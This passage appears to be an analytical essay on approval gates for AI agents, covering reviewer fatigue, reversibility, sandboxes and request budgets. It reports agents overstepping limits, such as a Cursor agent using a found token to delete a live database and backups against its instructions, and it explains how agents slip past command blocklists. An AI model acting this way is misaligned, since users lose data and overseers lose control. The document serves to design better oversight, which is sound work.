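The formula also shows when a more detailed prompt is worth the reading time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 45.0% of harmful requests and 8.3% of harmless ones with the short prompt. With the fullest prompt, they refused 75.8% and 14.2%, but took about 17 seconds longer to answer. If 1% of requests are harmful and each mistaken refusal wastes five minutes, the short prompt is worth showing once the average harmful action would do harm equivalent to about two and a half hours of lost time, and the fullest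 prompt becomes the better choice at about three hours. Both thresholds are probably too low, since people tend to miss more when harm is rare.

The formula assumes that the gate doesn't change people's other behavior. If a team relies on a careless approver and stops checking its backups, the gate is worse than having no gate.

### The same command can be harmless or ruinous

A reversibility-based gate depends on knowing whether an action can be undone, and the command alone often doesn't show this. `rm -rf dist/` deletes a folder that a project can usually rebuild in seconds, but it also permanently deletes any file whose only copy was saved there. Deleting `login-redesign` from the programmer's own machine is harmless if the server has the same version, but can destroy a week's work that the programmer hasn't uploaded. Grigorev's `terraform destroy` would presumably have removed only the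 duplicates if the current state file had still been in place.

Codex's default mode relies on version control to make edits in the project folder reversible. This is a sensible approximation, but git can restore only what somebody has saved to it. It doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has set it to ignore, which often include passwords and large data files. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent may be able to delete.

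The same deletion can be reversible by one route and permanent by another. In April 2026, a Cursor agent working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud company Railway that held the live database and its backups. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* adds that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless explicitly asked.

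Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an access token it had found on the user's machine to send the command directly to Railway's servers, which deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. An approval gate that classified volume deletions by how the website handled them would have treated this one as reversible and let it through.

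A deletion can be irreversible even if someone has set up a backup. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (October 2026) describes an agent that reportedly wiped the finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup system had failed, so the makers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

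### Effects that the command doesn't show

In one of the 290 reports, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. On most systems, `~` means the user's home folder. The agent hadn't marked it as a plain file name, so the command deleted the home folder instead. A programmer could have spotted the mistake, but only by thinking about what that one character meant.

Other commands run scripts whose contents the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested coding agents on 11 routine jobs, such as checking code for errors, in which the command also deleted or overwrote files it shouldn't have touched. Claude Code, running on a model from early 2026, let the damage happen in 10 of them. In the other, it examined the program first and asked the user. Codex asked in all 11, but only because the commands needed to leave its sandbox. Its prompts didn't mention the damage, so a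 user would have had little reason to refuse.

Agent software often tries to catch dangerous commands by matching their text against a list, which contributed to 52 of the reports. If the list contains `rm`, an agent can still delete the file with `find -delete` or a line of Python. These alternatives don't trigger an approval request, so even an attentive reviewer wouldn't see them.

### Leaks

Leaks made up 17% of the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Reading a password file doesn't change anything on the computer, so a gate that checks only for lasting changes will allow it. If the agent then sends the password to someone else, restoring the computer won't undo the leak. The owner can replace a leaked password, but has no similar remedy for a leaked private email.

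People may also be less careful about letting an agent read data, since nearly all respondents Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant read-only access. A gate could require approval before every message or web request, because either can carry data out, but agents make so many web requests that this would bring back many of the prompts. Requiring approval before the agent opens a sensitive file would interrupt people less often, if someone has identified which files are sensitive.

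### When permitted steps add up to harm

Suppose the branch `login-redesign` exists only on the programmer's machine and the server. Deleting either copy is reversible as long as the other exists. If a gate has classified both deletions as reversible in advance, the agent can delete both copies without asking for approval, and the branch is lost. To prevent this, the gate would have to check before each deletion whether another copy still exists.

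In Hossain and colleagues' example, which has the same structure, an agent asks to send full invoices to an auditor who should get only the totals. Creating `report.csv` and emailing the auditor were each harmless on their own. They call this a cumulative violation, unlike a local one, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, which is visible in the request itself.

Participants found cumulative violations harder to judge than local ones, even with a complete log of the earlier steps. They approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations (36%) and 10 of 40 local ones (25%). When the prompt also explained the combined effect, they approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations (27.5%) and 7 of 40 local ones (17.5%).

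The researchers also built software to detect such violations. It records which files the agent used to make each new file, so `report.csv` stays linked to the full invoices however often the agent copies or renames it. Before an important action, the software compares the combined effect of the agent's actions with the user's original instructions. It blocks the action if it finds a violation or the records are too incomplete to tell.

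They tested it with two small open models, each in 120 runs that contained an attack:

| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions carried out, first model | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Harmful actions carried out, second model | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Harmless tasks completed, first model | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Harmless tasks completed, second model | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

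In a separate test, the software detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It detected only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps, which suggests that a gate misses many violations if it judges each action separately. But the software depends on good records. When some were missing and it blocked every unclear case, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%. The test also used only 24 types of attack, and real attackers would look for others.

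### When sorting by reversibility still works

An approval gate can fail in all these ways and still be worth having, because sorting actions by reversibility removes most requests. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Sorting gets easier if the system makes more actions reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a filesystem that holds every change in a separate area until the user accepts it. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with this filesystem and 0.9 times without it, and completed about as many tasks. With the filesystem, it never needed the user for tasks inside the project folder. Codex also averaged 0.4 using its sandbox.

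Requiring approval only for irreversible actions can make people more or less safe, depending on how many harmful actions the gate wrongly lets through and how careful the reviewer was before. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions would do irreversible harm, and the gate misclassifies three of them as reversible. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of harmful actions when asked about everything now has to catch a little over 19% of the remaining seven to do as well, which seems achievable with far fewer requests. But a reviewer who caught 80% would do worse even after catching all seven. Sorting actions this way therefore helps most when reviewers have largely stopped reading requests, and it can increase harm when they read carefully.

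An approval gate for irreversible actions also helps less when an agent's main job is to send messages or spend money, because many of the agent's actions are hard to take back and few are harmless enough to skip approval. Coding agents are a good fit because they mostly edit files.

Somebody also has to notice the damage while it can still be undone. Where the 290 reports made the timing clear, users noticed at once in 83% of cases, later in 10% and never in 8%. A 48-hour delay doesn't protect someone who discovers the loss a week later. Undoing the damage can also be difficult. Of the cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took considerable effort and 40% were partly or wholly beyond recovery. So even for a reversible action, L in the formula is seldom zero.

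Finally, the agent must not be able to destroy the means of recovery along with the data, as happened to Grigorev's automatic backups. He now keeps additional backups that Terraform doesn't control. Every night, a separate program builds a new database from the latest automatic backup and runs a query to check that it works.

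## How many requests to send: two models and a worked example

The formula for a gate's value treats the catch rate as fixed. If people become less careful with each request, a gate that sends more requests shows them more of the harmful actions but also makes them more likely to approve each one. Beyond some point, sending more requests would make the agent less safe.

### A reviewer who wears out

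Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for a coding agent. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run without a prompt, and the others go to a person. The chance r that this person catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests they have had so far:

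r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review without making a mistake. Each further request lowers the share of dangerous actions they catch by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 100% of dangerous actions up to the 25th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th on.

Turan also assigns a cost to each decision the software can make:

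| What the action is | Software lets it run | Software sends it to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these values, if an action is either safe or should be blocked, the software should ask for approval once the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2%. At 2%, the expected harm of not asking (2% of 50) equals the burden of asking, which is 1.

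Turan tried the software on 125 actions chosen to be difficult. Some were deletion commands in disguise, and others were harmless but looked alarming, such as `rm -rf node_modules`, which deletes files a project can download again. The software separated the two kinds so poorly that it could avoid letting any dangerous action run only by sending practically everything. If the reviewer never tired, that would also be the cheapest policy. With a reviewer who tires, sending everything is no longer the safest:

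| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the software sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the agent sends all 125 actions, the reviewer judges about the last 60 at the lowest catch rate. If the agent sends only 80, some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer catches enough more of the others to make up for it.

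Turan states that this result describes a model, not people. The decline, its speed and the 20% floor are all assumptions. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start.

The labels are uncertain too. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous, then had a language model label the same actions as three personas (cautious, pragmatic and strict about rules) to estimate how much human reviewers would disagree. The personas agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. The majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time.

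The best shares in the table shouldn't be used to set a real gate, because 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous. Of those 83, 52 only need approval, so a careful person might rightly approve some of the actions that the model counts as getting through. The more useful idea is that capacity is a number of requests, not a share of actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, a gate that sends 3% of them makes 30 requests, which exceeds a capacity of 25.

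Volume can also be exploited, since an attacker may try to hide a harmful request among many harmless ones.

### Earlier work on tired experts

Turan credits the idea of a reviewer who tires to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases to answer itself and which to pass to a human expert. Most earlier methods treated the expert as equally accurate all day. The paper's method, FALCON, tracks how many cases the expert has already handled.

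The experts in these tests were simulated. Their accuracy rose during a short warm-up, then fell along an S-shaped curve toward a floor. In one task, sorting 200 pictures per session, accuracy started at 70% to 90%, peaked at 80% to 100% and fell toward 40% to 50%. FALCON learned by trial and error when to pass a picture to the expert, within upper and lower limits on the expert's workload. It was more accurate than methods that ignored fatigue, whatever share of the work the expert did. This is good evidence that software can adjust for a decline in accuracy if there is one, but it can't show how steep the decline is in people.

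*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) is a little more realistic because it bases some of its simulated experts on records of people labeling everyday pictures. The records included nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy still dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second half of a session. The paper's system sends an expert fewer cases when their recent answers were wrong, without assuming that accuracy follows a particular curve.

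Doing the same with an approval gate would be hard, because there is rarely any feedback on whether an answer was right. A mistaken approval may go unnoticed until somebody needs the deleted branch, and a mistaken refusal may never be noticed.

### Two gates compared

With measured catch rates, the trade-off is less dramatic than in Turan's model. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and one of them, chosen at random, is harmful. Gate A flags 95% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones. Gate B flags 80% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. The reviewer refuses 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly the rates Anthropic found early in a session and after 50 or more prompts.

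| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | about 101 | about 11 |
| Chance that the gate flags the harmful action | 95% | 80% |
| Chance that the reviewer then refuses it | 10.9% | 17% |
| Chance that the harmful action is stopped | about 10% | about 14% |

Gate A's 10.9% is the average over its 101 requests, (50 × 17% + 51 × 5%) / 101. Gate B misses more harmful actions itself but stops more of them overall. The reviewer answers about 80 requests for each harmful action stopped under gate B, compared with about 970 under gate A.

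Gate B leads only because the reviewer refuses less often as requests accumulate. If the reviewer kept refusing 17% throughout, gate A would do better, with 16% against gate B's 14%. Gate A would still lead as long as the catch rate after the 50th request stayed above roughly 12%. One person's rate could fall less than Anthropic's two rates suggest, and spreading gate A's requests over three days might also keep the reviewer at the higher rate.

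Both gates still let most harmful actions through. Even if a gate sent the reviewer only the harmful action, the reviewer would stop it just 17% of the time. If the reviewer refused 60% of harmful requests, for example because the prompts were clearer, gate B would stop 48% of harmful actions instead of 14%. Sending fewer requests helps, but raising the reviewer's catch rate would help more.

With the reviewer from Turan's model and a capacity of 25, gate A would stop the harmful action 52% of the time and gate B 80%. Sending fewer requests protects reviewers' attention, so it helps most when they are attentive to begin with.

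### When to check a long task

A gate applies to one action at a time, but a person can also review an agent's work at intervals. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied where to place these checks so that a task takes as little time as possible. They first watched eight people supervise agents that booked trips, filled shopping carts, edited images, processed invoices and played a cooking game.

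Most participants worked in the same cycle:

1. They confirmed whether the result looked right.
2. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps in order until they found the first wrong one.
3. They told the agent how to correct it.
4. The agent redid that step and the ones after it.

Frequent checks take up time even when nothing is wrong. With rare checks, the person has more steps to search after an error and the agent has more to redo. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time to finish the task is

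T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + T\*(m − 1)]

T\*(j) is the expected time from step j to the end if all later checks are in the best places. The first two terms cover the check itself and the case in which it finds nothing wrong. The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j and covers the cases in which the check finds an error. In each case, the person inspects m − i steps to find the error, the agent redoes everything from there to step j, and the task continues from the last correct step. The time spent explaining a correction doesn't affect the schedule, because the person has to correct every error wherever the checks are.

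The formula is recursive because the best place for one check depends on where the later ones are. A program therefore starts with the check that always comes at the end of the task and works backward.

In the paper's example, five steps succeed with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each confirmation, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. Once the person has verified step 1, the published schedule puts checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. Solving the equation from the start of the task gives checks only after steps 2 and 5. In both schedules, checks are closer together during the unreliable early steps than later on.

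The number of checks depends heavily on how reliable each step is. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded at most 70% of the time, but only one check, at the end, when each step succeeded 99% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in a shopping, an image-editing and a cooking task. Each person did every task once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them.

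Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when the error came late. People also spent 38% less time on each confirmation, because they only had to think about the most recent steps.

### Missed errors and steps that nobody can redo

The schedule assumes that people always notice an error when they check. In the first study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. A missed error is especially harmful under this schedule because the person then assumes all earlier steps are correct and later looks for the problem in the wrong place. The 48 participants had good reason to look closely, since six of their seven trials contained an error. If a reviewer catches only some errors, each check takes just as long but saves less time, so intermediate checks are worthwhile less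 often.

The schedule also assumes that the agent can redo any step, so an error only wastes time. Zhou and colleagues mention permanently deleted files as a case where this assumption fails, and leave mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

Suppose step 10 of a 16-step task permanently deletes the branch `login-redesign` from the shared server. The formula would then have to include the loss of the branch instead of the time to redo that step. The check would also have to come before step 10, and the person would need to see the proposed command as well as the work so far, because the command itself may be the mistake.

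If each step is 99% reliable, the original schedule has only the final check, which comes after the branch is gone. The chance that at least one of the first ten steps is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Assume that any such error leads to the loss of a branch somebody needs, and that a check takes 10 seconds, as in the simulation. If the reviewer catches every error, a check before step 10 is worthwhile when losing the branch would destroy more than about 105 seconds of work. The threshold rises to about 13 minutes if the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did. A week's work on a branch is far above both thresholds, so the schedule should include the check even though the agent is very reliable.

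*Guarded Commits* (2026) also proposes placing each approval directly before an irreversible action. Before it acts, the software must find a valid record of the approval, tied to the evidence the reviewer saw. Otherwise the agent could change the list of branches after the programmer had approved it.

When a step is reversible, the agent can often learn what the user wants by going ahead. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that an action is informative if the user can respond with a correction. For example, a programmer who sees an unwanted edit can object and have the agent undo it.

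### What a request should be worth

Both models imply that an agent should ask for confirmation when asking prevents more expected loss than it causes, including the loss from users giving less attention to later requests.

Most of this rule is old. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that read incoming emails and helped users schedule the meetings mentioned in them. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help, then did nothing, asked the user or opened the calendar, depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks.

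*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents built on language models. The agent estimates how good its best choice would be now and how good it would be, on average, after an answer. It asks only if the improvement exceeds a fixed penalty per question. In 18 of 20 test conditions, this method matched or beat the best rival, even when the researchers had tuned the rival by hand for the task.

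A fixed cost per question still ignores the effect on later requests. Leaving aside harmless actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake, the full rule is to ask if

p × c × L > k + d × H

As before, p is the chance that the action is harmful, c the catch rate, L the loss and k the burden of time and interruption. The last term accounts for the loss of attention. It is d × H, where d is how much this request lowers the catch rate and H is the total harm expected from later requests.

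Suppose a programmer catches 80% of harmful requests and has 50 more to come in the session. One in 100 is harmful and would cost 600 minutes of work, so H is 300 minutes. In the phone experiment, each warning with a fixed appearance lowered the odds of refusal by 2.7%. At a catch rate of 80%, that is a drop of about 0.4 percentage points, which makes the attention cost about 1.3 minutes. Reading the request takes 20 seconds, so most of its cost falls on later requests. The total is about 1.6 minutes, which the programmer could compare with the benefit of asking about different actions:

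| Action | Chance of harm | Loss in minutes | Expected loss avoided in minutes | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that git can restore | 3% | 5 | 0.12 | No |
| Install a software package | 0.2% | 600 | 0.96 | No |
| Delete a shared branch | 1% | 600 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Delete the only copy of a database | 0.1% | 30,000 | 24 | Yes |

The file edit is the action most likely to be harmful, but it is the least worth asking about. For this reason, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) warns against relying on a fixed probability threshold. If the programmer ignored the attention a request takes, installing the package would also seem worth asking about.

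Each request reduces attention to the ones that follow, so an extra request does the most harm at the start of a session and none at the very end. It also does little harm when the person hardly reads the requests. At a catch rate of 5%, another request lowers the rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, but asking such a person achieves little.

These numbers are only illustrative, since the decline figure comes from students installing apps. A developer who can't estimate d could instead set a request budget, a limit on confirmation requests per person in a given period, and reserve those requests for the actions with the highest expected loss.

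### One person, several agents

Agents that share a supervisor also compete for that person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for missing information themselves, ask a person, or continue with other parts of their task. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. The paper calculates how much two tasks delay each other by sharing that person, and calls this the "pairwise price of shared attention".

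In this model, no ranking based on each agent's own situation is always best, because the most urgent question depends on what else is waiting. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for the loss one question causes another by delaying it had average losses 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. These losses come entirely from waiting, since the person in the model always answers correctly. If the reviewer grew careless, each question would also make later answers worse.

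If an employee supervises agents from different companies, each agent's requests use up attention that the others need, as with cookie banners. Böhme suggested taxing the use of attention to deal with this kind of problem. An employer could do something similar by giving all of the employee's agents a shared budget for requests.

### What happens when the budget runs out

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) tested limits on how many clarifying questions an agent may ask. Eight language models handled customer-service tasks for simulated users, who revealed some of their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents averaged 2.84 questions per session. The researchers measured the burden on users by counting questions and adding a penalty for those that were hard to read or unnecessary. Limits of one to three questions reduced this burden by 36% to 73%, while the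 agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score.

A limit doesn't ensure that agents ask the right questions. When an agent also checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the burden fell by another 13% with little loss in the score. An agent requesting approval would similarly check whether the user has already named both the deletion and the branch.

Agents that had used up their questions continued without asking, which is reasonable when the worst result is a poor purchase. The tests also exempted confirmations that the service's own rules required. At an approval gate, continuing would let irreversible actions run without review once the agent ran out of requests. An agent with no requests left should leave `login-redesign` where it is and continue with work that git can undo.

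## Ways of asking less often, and how they performed in tests

A request budget limits how often an agent asks, but the developer still has to decide what happens to the actions the agent no longer asks about. Most products combine several approaches. Of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 16 let users limit where the agent can act and 14 accept standing rules. They found no product in which a model checks each action against what the user asked for, but Claude Code and Cursor now run this check by default.

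Standing rules seem like the most natural remedy. With a clear head, the user makes one decision in place of many, and the agent doesn't have to interrupt.

### Rules that users write themselves

Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 American adults who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting email to getting the user to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the job, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

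One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight run and passing ten to the participant. The last group first set four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran without a request.

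| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach stopped, by anyone or anything | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules removed about 40% of the requests, but more overreach went ahead. Yan estimates that the share of overreach stopped by people with rules was 20.1 percentage points lower than the share stopped by people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between people with rules and the automated group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

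People who wrote rules spent about 45 seconds less answering requests than the group that approved everything, but writing the rules took them about 31 seconds. The remaining difference is too small and uncertain to count as a saving. The difference would grow over weeks of use, because people write the rules only once.

Most of the rules still required asking the user. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask me first" for all four categories. Some programmers have a similar preference. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time.

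The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them, or 66.8%. Only 15 overreach actions ran because a rule allowed them. Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking any legitimate action, but only 10 people chose it. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and an assistant might well need a bank statement for a later task.

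### Why fewer requests didn't bring more care

The group with rules had the highest approval rate for each of the seven overreach actions. These are five of them:

| Overreach, share approved when asked | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
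| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Selection could explain some of this. People who distrusted the assistant could choose "never", so the refusals they would have given are missing from these figures. But even counting everything the "never" rules blocked, 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% where people were asked about every action.

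Differences in how common overreach was don't explain the result either. Overreach made up 39% of requests when people were asked to approve every action, 52% when they had rules and 70% under automated review. Radiologists found a larger share of cancers when cancers were common, so the people asked to approve every action should have done worst, but they did best. Participants who got fewer requests spent longer on each, about 9 seconds with rules and 12 under automated review, compared with 8 when they were asked about every action, but the extra time didn't lead to more refusals.

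Fewer requests didn't help, probably because nobody was tired. Eighteen requests in under two and a half minutes are too few to tire anyone, and asking less often can only preserve attention that the extra requests would have used up. Anthropic's paid testers also missed most of the dangerous commands they saw early in their sessions.

People with rules may have approved *more* because requests meant something different to them. Participants under automated review had read that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so they could take each request as a sign of doubt. For people with rules, a request meant only that the action belonged to a category they had wanted to hear about. They may also have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, although the groups differed widely in how much overreach they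 stopped. Yan's data can't confirm either explanation. That would take an experiment that varied only the wording of the requests.

The automated group's result weakens the case for approval gates in general. The model had sent all seven overreach actions for approval, so if it had blocked actions instead of asking about them, none of the seven would have gone ahead. It would also have blocked three actions the job required, including booking the ride to the airport. Claude Code's auto mode takes roughly this approach of blocking instead of asking.

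### How far Yan's result reaches

Overreach in this experiment means any action outside the assigned task, which isn't always harmful. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may simply want it. But participants had said beforehand what they would want the assistant to do in similar situations. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an overreach action later got a request for it under an "ask" rule, and they approved 24 of these requests. They may not have cared much either way, since no real money or messages were at risk.

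The session was also too short to test the main argument for rules, that they spare people hundreds of requests. If someone who approves every action stops 60% of overreach at first but 40% after a month, they end up doing no better than the people with rules. In the phone experiment, the catch rate fell by more than that in three weeks.

Assignment to the groups was only partly random. Of the first 94 people in the analysis, 34 had approved every action, 44 had the automated review and 16 had written rules, so Yan recruited more people for the rules group alone. The result holds without these later recruits. Among the first 94, people with rules stopped 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved everything.

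The uneven split is more concerning. If participants were equally likely to be in each group, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 600 tries. One possible reason is that more people quit when they had to write rules first. If so, those who stayed may have been a different kind of person.

The rules would also work less well in practice than in the experiment, where Yan had sorted every action by hand. Real software has to decide which tools can delete things or spend money. Yan built a version that used a language model to sort tools by their descriptions. With this version, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it shouldn't have. When uncertain cases went to the user instead, the figures were 11% and 7%.

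The rules in today's products have other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues point out that many are only plain-language instructions, which nothing enforces. Rules also tend to loosen over time, because each click on "always allow" adds a permission, and only two of the 21 products offered any way to narrow permissions.

Yan's results suggest that narrower rules would help, since people who won't say "always" or "never" about all messages might say it about messages to one person. If a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, an agent could offer a rule for just that colleague, which the user would still have to confirm.

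### Sandboxes

A sandbox makes many requests unnecessary by limiting what an action can damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, but blocks network access by default. These limits hold even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

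This leaves 16 of every 100 prompts, and they tend to be the ones worth reading. For example, the agent needs network access to delete `login-redesign` from the shared server, so it has to ask.

The 84% figure refers to the number of prompts, though, and doesn't measure harm. A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, so an agent can still wipe out a day's unsaved work in the project folder. Its protection also depends on what the owner has left outside it. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of Jason Lemkin's database to settings that let Replit's agent write to the live system during development work.

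Approving a web address doesn't guarantee that data are safe, because an agent that can reach a service can use everything the service offers, including uploads. Anthropic now thinks of each address on the approved list as giving the agent a set of abilities, not just permission to connect.

In Claude Code, a person can still approve a command to run outside the sandbox, so a tired user can undo the protection with a click. Anthropic chose a stricter design for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work whose users mostly can't read shell commands. The first version ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, and no part of the system could grant exceptions. This design is better where people can't judge the requests, but it prevents the agent from doing any work that would need an exception.

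### Approving a plan

When an agent presents a plan for approval, the user can make one decision instead of answering dozens of prompts, and makes it while thinking about the task.

By Anthropic's count, users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permissions. The gap is smaller than it looks because a plan covers many actions. If a task sets off 16 prompts and a user has a 3% chance of refusing each one, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. Refusals probably cluster in certain tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it means the figures don't prove that people examine plans more closely than prompts.

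A better test is whether people notice bad plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much users could take part in each stage. Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes as the agent carried them out. But it didn't help them judge when to trust the result, apparently because a wrong plan could look as plausible as a right one. It also took a lot of mental effort, and in some tasks users made the plan worse.

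Even a good plan may not describe what the agent ends up doing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent's plan accurately described what it would do. A plan to "delete stale branches" leaves the agent to decide which branches are stale, so approving it shouldn't count as permission to delete a specific branch such as `login-redesign`.

### Predicting the user's answer

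An agent wouldn't have to ask the user if software could predict the answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this idea on requests to share personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked about 200 people which data an imagined assistant could pass to various tools. A language model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier answers and those of people with similar preferences.

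The model's predictions were right 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests a person would have refused. People agreed to most requests, so always saying yes would have been right 69% of the time. With no earlier answers to learn from, the model did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. With the user's answers from one to four tasks, it was right 77.7% of the time.

When the researchers kept only the predictions the model was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered just 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, such a system would answer 26, get one or two wrong, and leave 74 to the user. The test was also easier than real use, because it included only cases where people had chosen "always share" or "never share" and left out answers for one occasion only, which made up more than half of the answers in the study.

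Accurate predictions of users' answers don't necessarily improve safety. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so a program that approved everything would predict their answers with 97% accuracy and stop nothing. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues often shared data that the task didn't require, and a model that learns from such answers will copy the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on the approvals of tired users, the agents may learn to write confident, easy-to-skim requests that get a quick yes.

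Google's Chrome browser uses predictions more safely, because it predicts which requests users will refuse. Engedy, Porter and colleagues (2021) reported in *Shhh...be Quiet!* that websites' requests to send notifications made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. Desktop users granted only 10% of them. Chrome therefore began to replace some of these prompts with a small icon in the address bar, which users can click if they want the notifications and otherwise ignore.

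*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a test of this design on 40 million users. The refusal rate fell by 22.5% on desktop computers and 30.0% on Android phones, while the approval rate fell by only 3.7% and 5.0%. So the quiet version spared people many refusals, and they missed few permissions they wanted.

At first, Chrome used the icon mainly for sites that almost everyone refused and for people who had just refused three requests in a row. It later added a model that runs on the user's device and considers how the person answered earlier prompts and whether they had just clicked on the page. In more than 20 million requests from June 2023, Chrome consulted the model for 43% of notification prompts and made 96% of those quiet. Harbach and colleagues report that over 99% of the predicted refusals were correct. That figure may overstate the model's accuracy,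 because people can't grant a request they overlook, and 51% of those surveyed hadn't noticed the icon.

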